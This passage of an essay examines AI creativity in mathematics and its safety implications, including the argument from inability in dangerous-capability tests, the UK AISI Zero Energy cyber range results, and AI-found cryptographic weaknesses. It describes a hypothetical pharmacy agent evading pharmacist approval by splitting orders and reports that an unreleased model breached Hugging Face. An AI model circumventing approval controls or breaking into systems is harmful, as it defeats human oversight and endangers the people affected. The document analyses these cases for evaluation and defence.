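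Mathematicians have since worked out where the three matching points come from. The number 30 is the product of the primes 2, 3 and 5, so you can split it into one prime times the other two in three ways: 2 × 15, 3 × 10 and 5 × 6. A typical cubic polynomial has three factors, which you can group in the same three ways. The counterexample is a disguised form of this multiplication, restricted to a carefully chosen set of polynomials. One step still seems miraculous to Tao, who has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for why the restricted set is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space.

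Nobody disputes that the map is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* using Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. Who deserves credit is less clear than for the unit distance proof. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the map. He credited fellow mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work that led to the answer.

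In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a blogger describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the announcement, whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before someone found the counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found one. A model's training data ends at some date, so a model that doesn't look up later news will give an out-of-date answer. For this reason alone, anyone who asks a model whether a claimed discovery is plausible risks a false negative.

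### How many problems, and of what kind

Two results might have been lucky. Erdős's problems might also have suited AI unusually well, since Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reported in August 2026 that AI's greatest mathematical successes had been on problems he posed.

Both explanations became harder to believe on 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of papers by an unreleased model, covering most broad areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 open problems and that OpenAI listed results on 372, about 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of these as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing.

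Specialists had failed to solve these problems, so a 91% failure rate does not indicate poor performance. Pearson and colleagues also count repeated success across different fields as good evidence of creative ability.

OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a program that checks every step, for 42% of the results. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they had in mind. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and another 14 had needed repairs. These errors were found much faster than errors in research proposals, where a false positive can waste months of work.

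The broadest count, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for one year was four. In late November, Alpöge and internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Days later, still in November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) explains that computer scientists had treated this problem since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, the most famous problem in their own field.

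The number of mentions measures how much attention a problem gets rather than its depth or difficulty. A conjecture in a crowded field, or one used as an assumption in many papers, will rank above a deeper one that few people study. But the count doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about which problems are important, and those opinions may change once an AI system has solved a problem.

djbinder found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, although both of the results described in detail above are disproofs. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 78 of 372, in OpenAI's October release, though the two counts probably overlap.

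### Whether the models only recombine

Copying can't explain most of these results, because there was no proof to copy. Models do reuse other people's methods, however. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes recognising a favourite trick, which replaces a manifold (a curved space) with an object from ergodic theory, a different field. Sauer had used the trick in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work in another. The trick and both papers appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer thinks could hardly be further apart.

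The solutions stunned Sauer, who called them "deeply creative." Sauer repeats a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they keep reusing. If reusing a trick in an unexpected place isn't creative, then much of the best human mathematics isn't creative either.

The claim that models only interpolate is hard to test on proofs, since nobody has defined what lies between two proofs. A testable version is that a model will always reproduce the prevailing view. On the unit distance problem, the prevailing view was that Erdős was right, so blending the published opinions would have given the wrong answer. Claude's quick reply about the Jacobian conjecture repeated the published record, which longer work with Claude Fable had overturned. A model may therefore stay close to its training data when it answers immediately but go well beyond it when it has time to try ideas and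 check them.

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan sees the May result as a conceptual advance built on existing literature. That seems right, and it raises a reasonable doubt about what happens when the literature lacks the right tools. A Quanta Magazine report from November 2026, *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, gives a possible example. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is roughly the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to generate all the others. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, but they didn't settle whether ranks have a limit.

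In Boden's terms, raising the record was exploratory. Finding out whether there is a limit may need an idea that isn't in the literature. But people haven't solved that problem either, so the models' failure to solve it doesn't show that they are worse than people at producing such ideas.

The hardest test on Hassabis's scale was to invent something like chess. The mathematical equivalent might be to open a new field or pose a conjecture that others find worth years of work. People posed all the problems in OpenAI's October release. Nicholas Williams says, in the same collection as Sauer, that mathematicians also have to think about what the good conjectures should be. The 2026 results are much better evidence that models can solve problems than that they can find them.

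### Cropley's ceiling

In November 2025, six months before the unit distance proof, David Cropley of the University of South Australia published an argument that language models can never reach a professional level of creativity. Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, describes how it works. Cropley multiplies effectiveness by novelty, each on a scale from 0 to 1, much as Simonton does:

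C = E × N

After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" is probable, so it is effective but not novel. "Growling cloud" would be novel, but it makes no sense. Cropley concludes that a model can gain novelty only by losing the same amount of effectiveness, so N = 1 − E and

C = E × (1 − E)

Creativity is 0.09 when E is 0.9 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when E is 0.5. Cropley places 0.25 at the boundary between everyday amateur creativity and professional expertise. In a University of South Australia press release (2025), he says that a skilled writer or artist can occasionally produce something truly original and effective, but that an LLM "never will."

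The algebra is correct, but it depends on equating the novelty of an idea with the improbability of a word. New ideas rarely need strange words. "Replace the Gaussian integers with a larger number field" is an ordinary sentence in number theory, and a specialist could guess most of it from the first few words, but nobody had guessed that it would help with Erdős's problem. A very improbable phrase can also contain no useful idea, as in "The cat sat on the growling cloud".

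A long text can be very improbable even when each of its words is predictable. Suppose every word in a 1,000-word argument has a probability of 0.9. Cropley's formula gives each word a score of only 0.09 because it is too predictable, yet the probability of the whole argument is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly one in 10⁴⁶. A dull letter of the same length could be just as improbable, so the probability of a whole text doesn't measure novelty either. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) tested perplexity, a standard measure based on word probabilities, and found that it reflects fluency rather than novelty.

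A better measure would compare the ideas themselves. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) tries this by having a language model reduce each solution to its core idea, then measuring how similar that idea is to the closest known one. The method depends on the model summarising accurately, but it doesn't reward unusual wording. However, it averages novelty and utility, so Simonton's cinderblock aeroplane could still get half marks for novelty alone.

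Cropley is right that more novel ideas tend to be less useful. In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), people rated a language model's answers in a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, and the ratings for originality and utility had a correlation of −0.49. Cropley's formula requires a correlation of −1. At −0.49, some answers can still be both very original and very useful, and a claim about a maximum depends on those answers.

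The formula would also apply to people. If someone used a language model to calculate a probability for every word in Erdős's 1946 paper, no word would score above 0.25, but Cropley wouldn't conclude from this that Erdős was an amateur.

Dolan mentions that the analysis simplifies the relationship between novelty and effectiveness and assumes that a model picks words in a basic way. More careful modelling might raise or lower the ceiling, but it wouldn't fix the inference from words to ideas. Cropley's description of AI writing as formulaic fits the prompted passages that expert readers rejected in 2025, but fine-tuning largely corrected that without changing the architecture.

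### Proofs that nobody yet understands

Some mathematicians accept that the proofs are correct and original but still think something important is missing. David Bessis made this case in *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), published in April 2026, before any of the results described here. It begins with a remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Bessis never wrote up his own best theorem. He announced it in a remark at the bottom of a conference slide, hoping a younger mathematician would develop it, and later realised that by claiming the result he had removed anyone else's incentive to do so. Credit in mathematics goes to whoever proves a theorem first, even if other people do more to make it understood.

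If the goal of mathematics is understanding, the value of a proof depends on what people learn from it. Thomas Bloom, who helped write the paper explaining the unit distance proof, gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof taught us anything new about the problem. He says it showed that number theory has more to offer this kind of geometry than anyone had suspected. OpenAI says the explanatory paper gives a much richer picture than the model's original proof. Tao and others explained the Jacobian counterexample after it was found, and part of the explanation is still missing.

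Bessis's argument is a good reason not to equate the 372 results with 372 papers that people have absorbed. Henry Wilton, another contributor to *Proofs and Prompts*, found that the quality of the write-ups varied wildly and expects that checking and digesting them will take months. But this concerns how valuable the results are so far. A proof that is hard to follow can still be creative, whoever wrote it, and its value can rise. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could use them to do new things.

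Solving a problem can also destroy some of its value. Wilton describes open problems as a resource, built up over decades or even centuries, that gives mathematicians long-term goals and a way to measure progress. Willison (2026) quotes Tao's worry that people are now mining the good ones "in a non-renewable fashion". Tao says even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a rush to solve it with AI, which gives researchers a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves.

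### Credit and moving goalposts

Qi Guo has proposed subtracting whatever AI can reproduce from the credit given to humans. The idea has some appeal for decisions about the future. For example, a department hiring a mathematician in 2027 may reasonably want to know what the candidate can do that a $100 run of a model cannot.

Judging past work by whether current models can reproduce it has two problems. A model may reproduce a proof only because the proof was in its training data, which shows nothing about how hard the idea was to find. And a mathematician who proved something in 2015 would lose credit each time the models improved, even though the work had not changed. AlphaGo's Move 37 would lose credit in the same way, now that it is ordinary for stronger programs. Credit for mathematics could instead depend on what was obvious at the time, as patents do.

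Guo's proposal concerns what people deserve, but it can easily lead to defining creativity as whatever is left after the subtraction. Under that definition, no AI system could ever be creative, because anything it produced would no longer count. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains about a "neverending shell game" in which people respond to each new achievement by saying that nobody ever doubted AI could do it, and that they will reconsider when it does the next thing.

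People can honestly raise the standard for creativity after a system meets it, because a success sometimes shows that a task needed less than they had thought. It would be reasonable to ask next whether a model can pose a good conjecture. To tell a better test from a moved goalpost, people can write the criterion down in advance and record that a system has met it before setting a new one. Someone who said in 2025 that a creative system would have to settle a famous open problem with an idea that surprised experts should accept that a system did so in May 2026.

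The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules predate AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* page. The institute hasn't decided who would get the money if an AI found the proof.

### A forecast that changed

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

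The change in Patel's forecast makes a large difference to anyone with a deadline. A laboratory that planned to have reliable methods for overseeing such systems by 2033 would have been roughly on time under the old forecast but three years late under the new one.

Mathematics may be a poor guide to other fields, because a model can check many of its own attempts quickly and with few resources. AI development has some of the same advantages, and models already choose experiments well when they can see the results. They are much worse at judging research proposals without testing them, and in medicine a single test can take years. Patel's forecast for AI research therefore has better support than the one for every field. But Cropley's ceiling was a bad basis for a plan, whether or not either date is right. Someone who relied on it in November 2025 would not have prepared for expert-level ideas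 from a language model, and the first widely recognised one arrived six months later.

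## Security tests and the assumption that nothing new will be found

A wrong forecast like Cropley's does the most damage when someone uses it to decide how closely to guard an AI system. The large AI developers have written rules for such decisions, usually called safety frameworks. A framework lists dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, defines levels for each, and states what precautions the developer must take when a model reaches a level. Some levels depend on whether the model can come up with something new, so underrating its creativity can lead directly to weaker precautions.

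### Risk levels that depend on novelty

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. It requires OpenAI not to release a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

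OpenAI describes two ways for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. One is to develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems without human help. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. The other is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. A hardened target is a system with strengthened defences. OpenAI draws a similar line in its biological category, between helping novices create known threats (High) and helping experts develop new ones (Critical).

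Novelty also affects which dangers OpenAI tracks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible for OpenAI to track it.

The word "novel" leaves open who the strategy must be new to. If a model combines two published techniques in a way that no known attacker has, an evaluator who expects a completely new technique might leave it at High, while one who accepts combinational creativity might move it to Critical. For the people defending a network, it matters more whether the defences were designed with that attack in mind, since an old, forgotten method may work as well as a new one.

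OpenAI announced this version of the framework in April 2025, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*. A critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the Critical threshold for cybersecurity "sounds extremely high". On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* put a model at that level for the first time. The company had said in August that it was rewriting the framework, but it used the existing threshold for this decision.

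### The argument from inability

A developer who wants to show that a model is below a threshold usually gives it dangerous tasks in a safe setting and reports that it failed. This is an argument from inability, which holds that the system is safe because it can't do the harmful thing. It can be a good argument, and it doesn't require knowing the system's goals, but it depends on the tests covering the ways the system could succeed.

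Suppose a hospital pharmacy wants an AI agent to manage its stock. A pharmacist has to approve any large order of a controlled drug, and the pharmacy needs to know whether the agent could get around that requirement. A tester thinks of four ways to do it and has the agent try each one ten times. All 40 attempts fail.

If the agent's true success rate is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 40 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁴⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

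p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

So the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 7%. At any higher rate, a run of 40 failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The same formula gives the bound for other numbers of attempts:

| Attempts, all of which failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10, all using one method | 26% |
| 40, divided equally among four methods | 7% |
| 299, divided in the same way | 1% |
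| 0, using a method nobody thought of | 100% |

Even 7% isn't very reassuring. An agent with that success rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in its next 40 attempts. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If a fault in the tester's software made every attempt fail, the 40 attempts would provide little more evidence than one.

The tester can lower the 7% by running more attempts at the four known methods, but will learn nothing from them about a fifth, such as splitting a large order into several small ones that don't need approval. An agent that only repeats familiar methods probably wouldn't find this. The argument from inability therefore often includes the assumption that the system won't come up with anything its testers haven't, which is what they need to find out.

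Sheth and colleagues define safety as the ability to identify, assess and reduce risks even when a system's output is new. They reject definitions that depend on a list of possible errors, because nobody can write that list in advance for a system that keeps producing new things. In the pharmacy, a daily cap on how much of each controlled drug can leave the store would stop the split orders, even though nobody had thought of them. Like Anthropic's advice to airlines, the cap limits the outcome rather than one way of reaching it.

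The tester could also give the agent a goal and let it look for its own method. If the agent failed, that would be better evidence that it can't reach the goal, because the test would no longer be limited to the tester's ideas. The test would still cover only one pharmacy's software, and the agent would have only as much time and money as the tester was willing to spend.

### The UK's hardest simulated network

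The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the results of a test like this on 1 December 2026. The test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks, called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as the institute's hardest range so far. The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no weak path built in for models to find. AISI told the models to gain control of the research systems and left them to work out the rest.

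Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The pharmacy calculation also works in reverse. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which gives a 95% lower bound of about 78% on its success rate, though again only for this network.

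The institute had spent five months building the range, and the models succeeded the first time it tested them. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." As recently as April, the institute had reported the first model to complete a much easier range, which simulated a small, weakly defended company.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had never seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Its account doesn't establish whether any of the techniques were historically new, but they were effective, and AISI hadn't planted them for the models to find. A test that checked only for known attacks could have missed them.

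Some of the test's limits made success easier than it would be against a real company:

- The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them.
- The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were watching for attacks and responding to them.
- One of the operating system's security features was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
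- The software lacked the latest security updates.
- A mistake in setting up the network gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended.

The set-up mistake resembles the gaps that search programs found in engineering tasks, and it makes the result harder to interpret. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. The institute still thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. Other limits probably made the models look weaker than they could be, as the institute says that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could all improve the results.

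A conclusion that a model can't do something can depend heavily on the target. The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra, and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of systems, but that this ability "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both evaluations may be right, because they used different targets and may have meant different things by "hardened". But anyone who had relied on Irregular's finding to argue that GPT-6 Astra couldn't break into a hardened network would have been wrong about Zero Energy.

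Irregular's tests of individual skills also gave little warning of the gap between the models. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated network attacks the averages were 100% and 94%. Yet on Zero Energy one model succeeded in every completed run and the other in none. This may be because a long attack needs many steps to go right. If an attack had 20 steps and a model got each one right 85% of the time but could not retry, it would complete the whole attack only 4% of the time. A modest improvement at each step can therefore take a model from almost always failing to almost always succeeding, so a developer who sees only the failures may not realise how close the next model is to success.

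### Weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet

People have long trusted encryption methods because experts have spent years trying to break them and failed. Most of these methods rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, but nobody has proved that the problems are hard. The experts' failures are good evidence about the attacks they tried, but weaker evidence about attacks they hadn't thought of.

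AI systems have now found new cryptographic attacks. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two that its researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The other targeted a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use.

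On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced more serious findings. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently discovered weaknesses in cryptography that the internet relies on for security. The weaknesses come from the mathematics itself, not from a mistake in a particular program, so experts had overlooked them for as long as people had used these systems. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. They haven't named the algorithms and are not publishing their methods or saying exactly when they made the discoveries.

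The companies told the American government first, and consulted it about what to disclose and when. On 2 December, three federal agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that the NSA, in a separate notice that day, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements. They may not conflict, because a weakness can be serious before it is easy to exploit. Attackers can also record encrypted messages now and read them years later, so people who need to keep secrets for a long time have a reason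 to act soon.

The NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say the American government's post-quantum standards use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027 and to move the most critical systems sooner. They have also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

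Outsiders can't check how new or serious the December discoveries are. Some cryptographic results are easy to verify. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours on a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result was a subtler improvement in speed and is harder to confirm, because even with a machine-checked proof, experts still have to check the formal statement. The public has only indirect evidence about the December discoveries, such as the government's warning and the companies' decision to move their own systems years early.

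The companies found the weaknesses because they test what their models can do in cryptography before releasing them. A developer sure that its models could only repeat known attacks would have had less reason to run these tests. It might have released a model that could find the weaknesses, and learned about them from somebody else.

### The risk of understating what models can do

The language researcher Samuel Bowman warned about this kind of error in his 2021 paper *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution*. Many researchers were worried about exaggerated claims for AI, and Bowman thought some of them had overcorrected. They cited failures of old systems as if they applied to current ones. They also reported poor scores on questions chosen because a model had got them wrong, without making clear that these scores were weak evidence of ordinary performance.

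Bowman argued that these habits are dangerous even when the motive is good. People who think language systems barely work will not prepare for the harm these systems can do, whether through misuse in the near future or larger effects later. Researchers also lose credibility when the public sees a system do something they said it couldn't.

The argument has become stronger since 2021 because models now change quickly. If the institute had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, a report that OpenAI's models couldn't break into Zero Energy would have been accurate, but false for the next model. Anyone who reports a failure should therefore include a sentence naming the model, the date and the conditions of the test, so that readers can tell when the result is out of date.

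### The cost of overstating it

False alarms also do harm, so Bowman's warning doesn't justify assuming the worst about every model. A developer that wrongly concludes that a model can find new flaws may stop it from doing any security work, including helping a hospital's own staff find and fix weaknesses. The hospital may then spend money on protection against an attack that doesn't exist and put off replacing an old, insecure system. Its staff may also ignore a real warning after a few false ones.

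On 30 November, before the government's warning, Anthropic published separate results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the new post-quantum methods. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, describes frightening headlines about these results and says there is no immediate threat. Someone who confused the two announcements might think the new standards were the broken ones and delay switching to them, which is the opposite of what the NSA advised.

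*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) gives a more precise account of the lattice results. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, explains that the new attack applies only to certain structured lattices and would need a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems in use. It doesn't improve on known attacks that use ordinary computers against the main lattice methods. She concludes that people should prepare now, not that cryptography is collapsing.

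A developer can lift an unnecessary restriction after better tests, but it can't undo an attack that has spread. This difference favours temporary precautions while the evidence is unclear, provided that someone has a duty to review them. Without that review, a restriction can easily become permanent, because nobody sees the useful work it prevented.

### Whether to slow the research

Goldwasser opposes slowing down research as a precaution against uncovering more weaknesses. She supports careful disclosure, so that people have time to protect their systems before anyone publishes an attack, but thinks this is different from slowing discovery. Cryptography became trustworthy through decades of open research in which experts attacked each other's methods. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries can be confined to one country or a few laboratories, so a slowdown by responsible researchers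 might only give others a chance to find the weaknesses first.

Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the outcome, which her article discloses. Her argument is still good, and the December announcement gives it some support. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others with similar models could do the same. The support would be stronger if the two companies had found the same weaknesses, but they haven't said whether they did.

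The main objection is that replacing the cryptography in banks, hospitals and government offices takes years, and even Anthropic and OpenAI need months to finish replacing it in their own systems. A thief could steal any new attack that a laboratory discovers before then, or a careless employee could leak it. A pause could therefore help if the laboratories that agreed to it were well ahead of everyone else. Goldwasser's argument is stronger if their lead is short, and Anthropic and OpenAI warn that "American labs are not the only research labs".

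## Tests of creativity, from Lovelace to Einstein

The UK AI Security Institute could tell whether a model had beaten Zero Energy by checking whether it controlled the research systems. Nobody can check for creativity so directly, so tests of it have to use an observable proxy. These proxies have ranged from a designer's inability to explain a program's output to the rediscovery of general relativity.

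### Output that the designer can't explain

Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine had no pretensions to originate anything, but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". On this view, the credit for anything surprising belongs to whoever wrote the instructions. Alan Turing replied in 1950 that machines often took him by surprise, and that people don't see every consequence of a fact as soon as they learn it. His reply shows that programmers can fail to foresee an output, but a defender of Lovelace can still credit them with it.

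In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned her objection into the Lovelace Test. A system passes with a particular output if it meets three conditions:

1. The system produced the output.
2. The output was not a fluke, such as a hardware error, but came from processes that the system can repeat.
3. The designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the system produced it by appealing to the system's architecture, stored knowledge and core functions.

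The second condition excludes accidents like Gaut's spilled paint. The third is meant to answer Lovelace's objection, because a designer who can't explain an output presumably didn't put it there. The test was hard for programs of the time to pass. Bringsjord and Ferrucci's story-writing program, BRUTUS, failed because they knew how every part of it worked.

Today the test can't distinguish creative work from routine writing, because it is either trivial or impossible to pass, depending on what counts as an explanation. Suppose a chatbot writes, "Thank you for your email, and I'm sorry for the delay." Its developers know roughly why, since people often write such sentences, but they can't trace how billions of trained values led to those words instead of similar ones. If the third condition requires an explanation that detailed, the apology passes. If it is enough to say that the model learned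 to produce likely and helpful text, then nothing a language model writes can pass, including the disproof of Erdős's conjecture.

The test can also reject good work. Mario Krenn always understood how his program searched for photon experiments, so its ten-dimensional design would fail the third condition, even though it surprised him and led to new physics. A poem could also stop counting as evidence of creativity if researchers invented a better tool for tracing a network's calculations.

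### Meeting a judge's constraints

In 2014 the computer scientist Mark Riedl proposed a version that doesn't depend on what the designer knows. A judge chooses a type of work, such as a story, and sets constraints in ordinary language. The system passes if the judge is satisfied that the result is that type of work and meets the constraints. A referee checks that the demands are realistic for an average person. In one of Riedl's examples, the system must write a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct the boy, and the girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat.

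The constraints prevent a system from passing with a stored answer. A judge who picks five constraints from a list of 1,000 has more than eight trillion possible combinations, and almost none of them will match an existing story. Riedl also suggested making the constraints harder in each round and scoring a system by the average number of rounds it passes with each judge. A system that passes four rounds with one judge, seven with another and ten with a third scores 7.

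Few programs could write such a story in 2014. Developers now train language models to follow detailed instructions, so the test mostly measures how well that training worked. The judge doesn't have to find the story original, or even good. Forty judges could each accept a story about the same lonely lighthouse keeper, as long as each story met its judge's requirements.

### Stating the criteria first

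In 2012 the computer scientist Anna Jordanous published a procedure that lets evaluators choose their own criteria but requires them to do so before they measure anything. They first define creativity, both in general and in the system's field, then turn that definition into testable standards, and finally test the system against them and report the results.

To help define creativity, Jordanous analysed the language of academic papers on the subject and identified 14 components, including originality, value, and independence. Their importance varies by field. For programs that improvise music, people put a lot of weight on interaction with other players, which would matter much less for a program that designs circuits.

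For the hospital pharmacy that wants a better way to load its vans, the standards might be that a plan is new to the pharmacists, saves at least five trips a week, and leaves refrigerated medicines in a warm van for no more than 30 minutes. Someone who wrote these down in advance couldn't later reject a successful plan for being obvious, or praise one that spoiled the medicines. They could still choose easy standards to flatter a system they had built, but other people would be able to see what the standards were.

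### Repeating a historic breakthrough

In May 2026 David Benrimoh, David Harel and three colleagues proposed a much harder test, the Einstein Test. An AI system has to repeat a major scientific breakthrough using only what people knew before it happened. The test has five stages:

1. The developers give a testing team the system's design and training procedure.
2. A committee of experts chooses a breakthrough that the developers don't know about in advance. The committee collects all the knowledge available up to that point and removes anything later. The system can train on this collection and consult it during the test, and the testers check that it has no other source of knowledge.
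3. The testers tell the system which problems scientists were facing. For special relativity, they might ask it to explain the behaviour of light. They have to avoid drawing attention to facts that turned out to be crucial only in hindsight.
4. A team of experts acts as the system's research assistant. If it asks for an experiment that was possible at the time, they supply the data. If the experiment was not possible, they say so, and the system can design another, which the experts then carry out.
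5. The system works until it announces an answer or gives up. The testers verify the answer formally, and the system passes if its theory is equivalent to the historical one or better.

Benrimoh and colleagues also suggest a forward-looking version, in which a system gets all current knowledge and has to produce a breakthrough. Mathematics already has something like this test in the open problems that AI systems solved in 2026.

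Hiding the target is sensible, because developers could otherwise prepare for it. Keeping the guidance neutral is much harder. Asking a system to explain the behaviour of light reveals that existing explanations are inadequate and that a better one is within reach. The scientists of the time had no such assurance, and they had many other puzzles to choose from.

The formal comparison causes trouble too. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, gives the formula for time in special relativity as seen by an observer moving at speed v:

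t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here t and x are the time and position of an event for an observer at rest, and c is the speed of light. Physicists such as Henri Poincaré used t′ before Einstein, but treated it as a "fictitious time". Einstein's radical step was to say that t′ was simply time. A system that copied the formula from the physics of 1904 could therefore have equations equivalent to Einstein's without having had his idea. The testers would also need to compare what the equations mean in the two theories, which takes judgment.

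Demis Hassabis described a similar test a few months earlier, at an Indian Institute of Science event on 17 February. In the transcript, IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), he suggested training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. He considers this a test of artificial general intelligence, which he defines as having all the cognitive abilities that humans have. He thought success was still a few years away.

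Passing Hassabis's test would be extraordinary, but failing it would not distinguish a system from nearly every physicist alive in 1911. The 1911 cutoff also makes the test easier, because Einstein had the central idea, that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, in 1907 and had published on it by 1911. The system could read about the idea in Einstein's own papers and would only have to finish the theory. To find out whether it could have had the idea itself, the testers would need to set the cutoff before 1907.

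### Models trained on old text

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried a small version of this. He trained a language model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, then gave it observations that later led to quantum mechanics and relativity. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Einstein explained it in 1905 by proposing that light carries its energy in separate packets. In September, *Science and Technology Daily*, summarising a feature in *Nature*, reported that Hla's model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is fairly close to Einstein's proposal, but the model didn't develop the idea. Most of its answers failed, and it often imitated the language of old physics without grasping how the phenomena were related.

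Even the good answer is hard to interpret. Isaac Newton thought light was a stream of particles, so a model trained on old books could have learned a similar idea from them. According to Hla's model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model also includes some data from after 1900. The card describes a cleaner version with 3.29 billion parameters, the values adjusted during training.

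Hla also gave his model a famous thought experiment by Einstein, in which a physicist in a closed lift accelerating through empty space sees dropped objects fall to the floor, just as they do on Earth. Einstein used this to connect gravity with acceleration, so the thought experiment would have been a very large hint if the model had gone on to produce general relativity.

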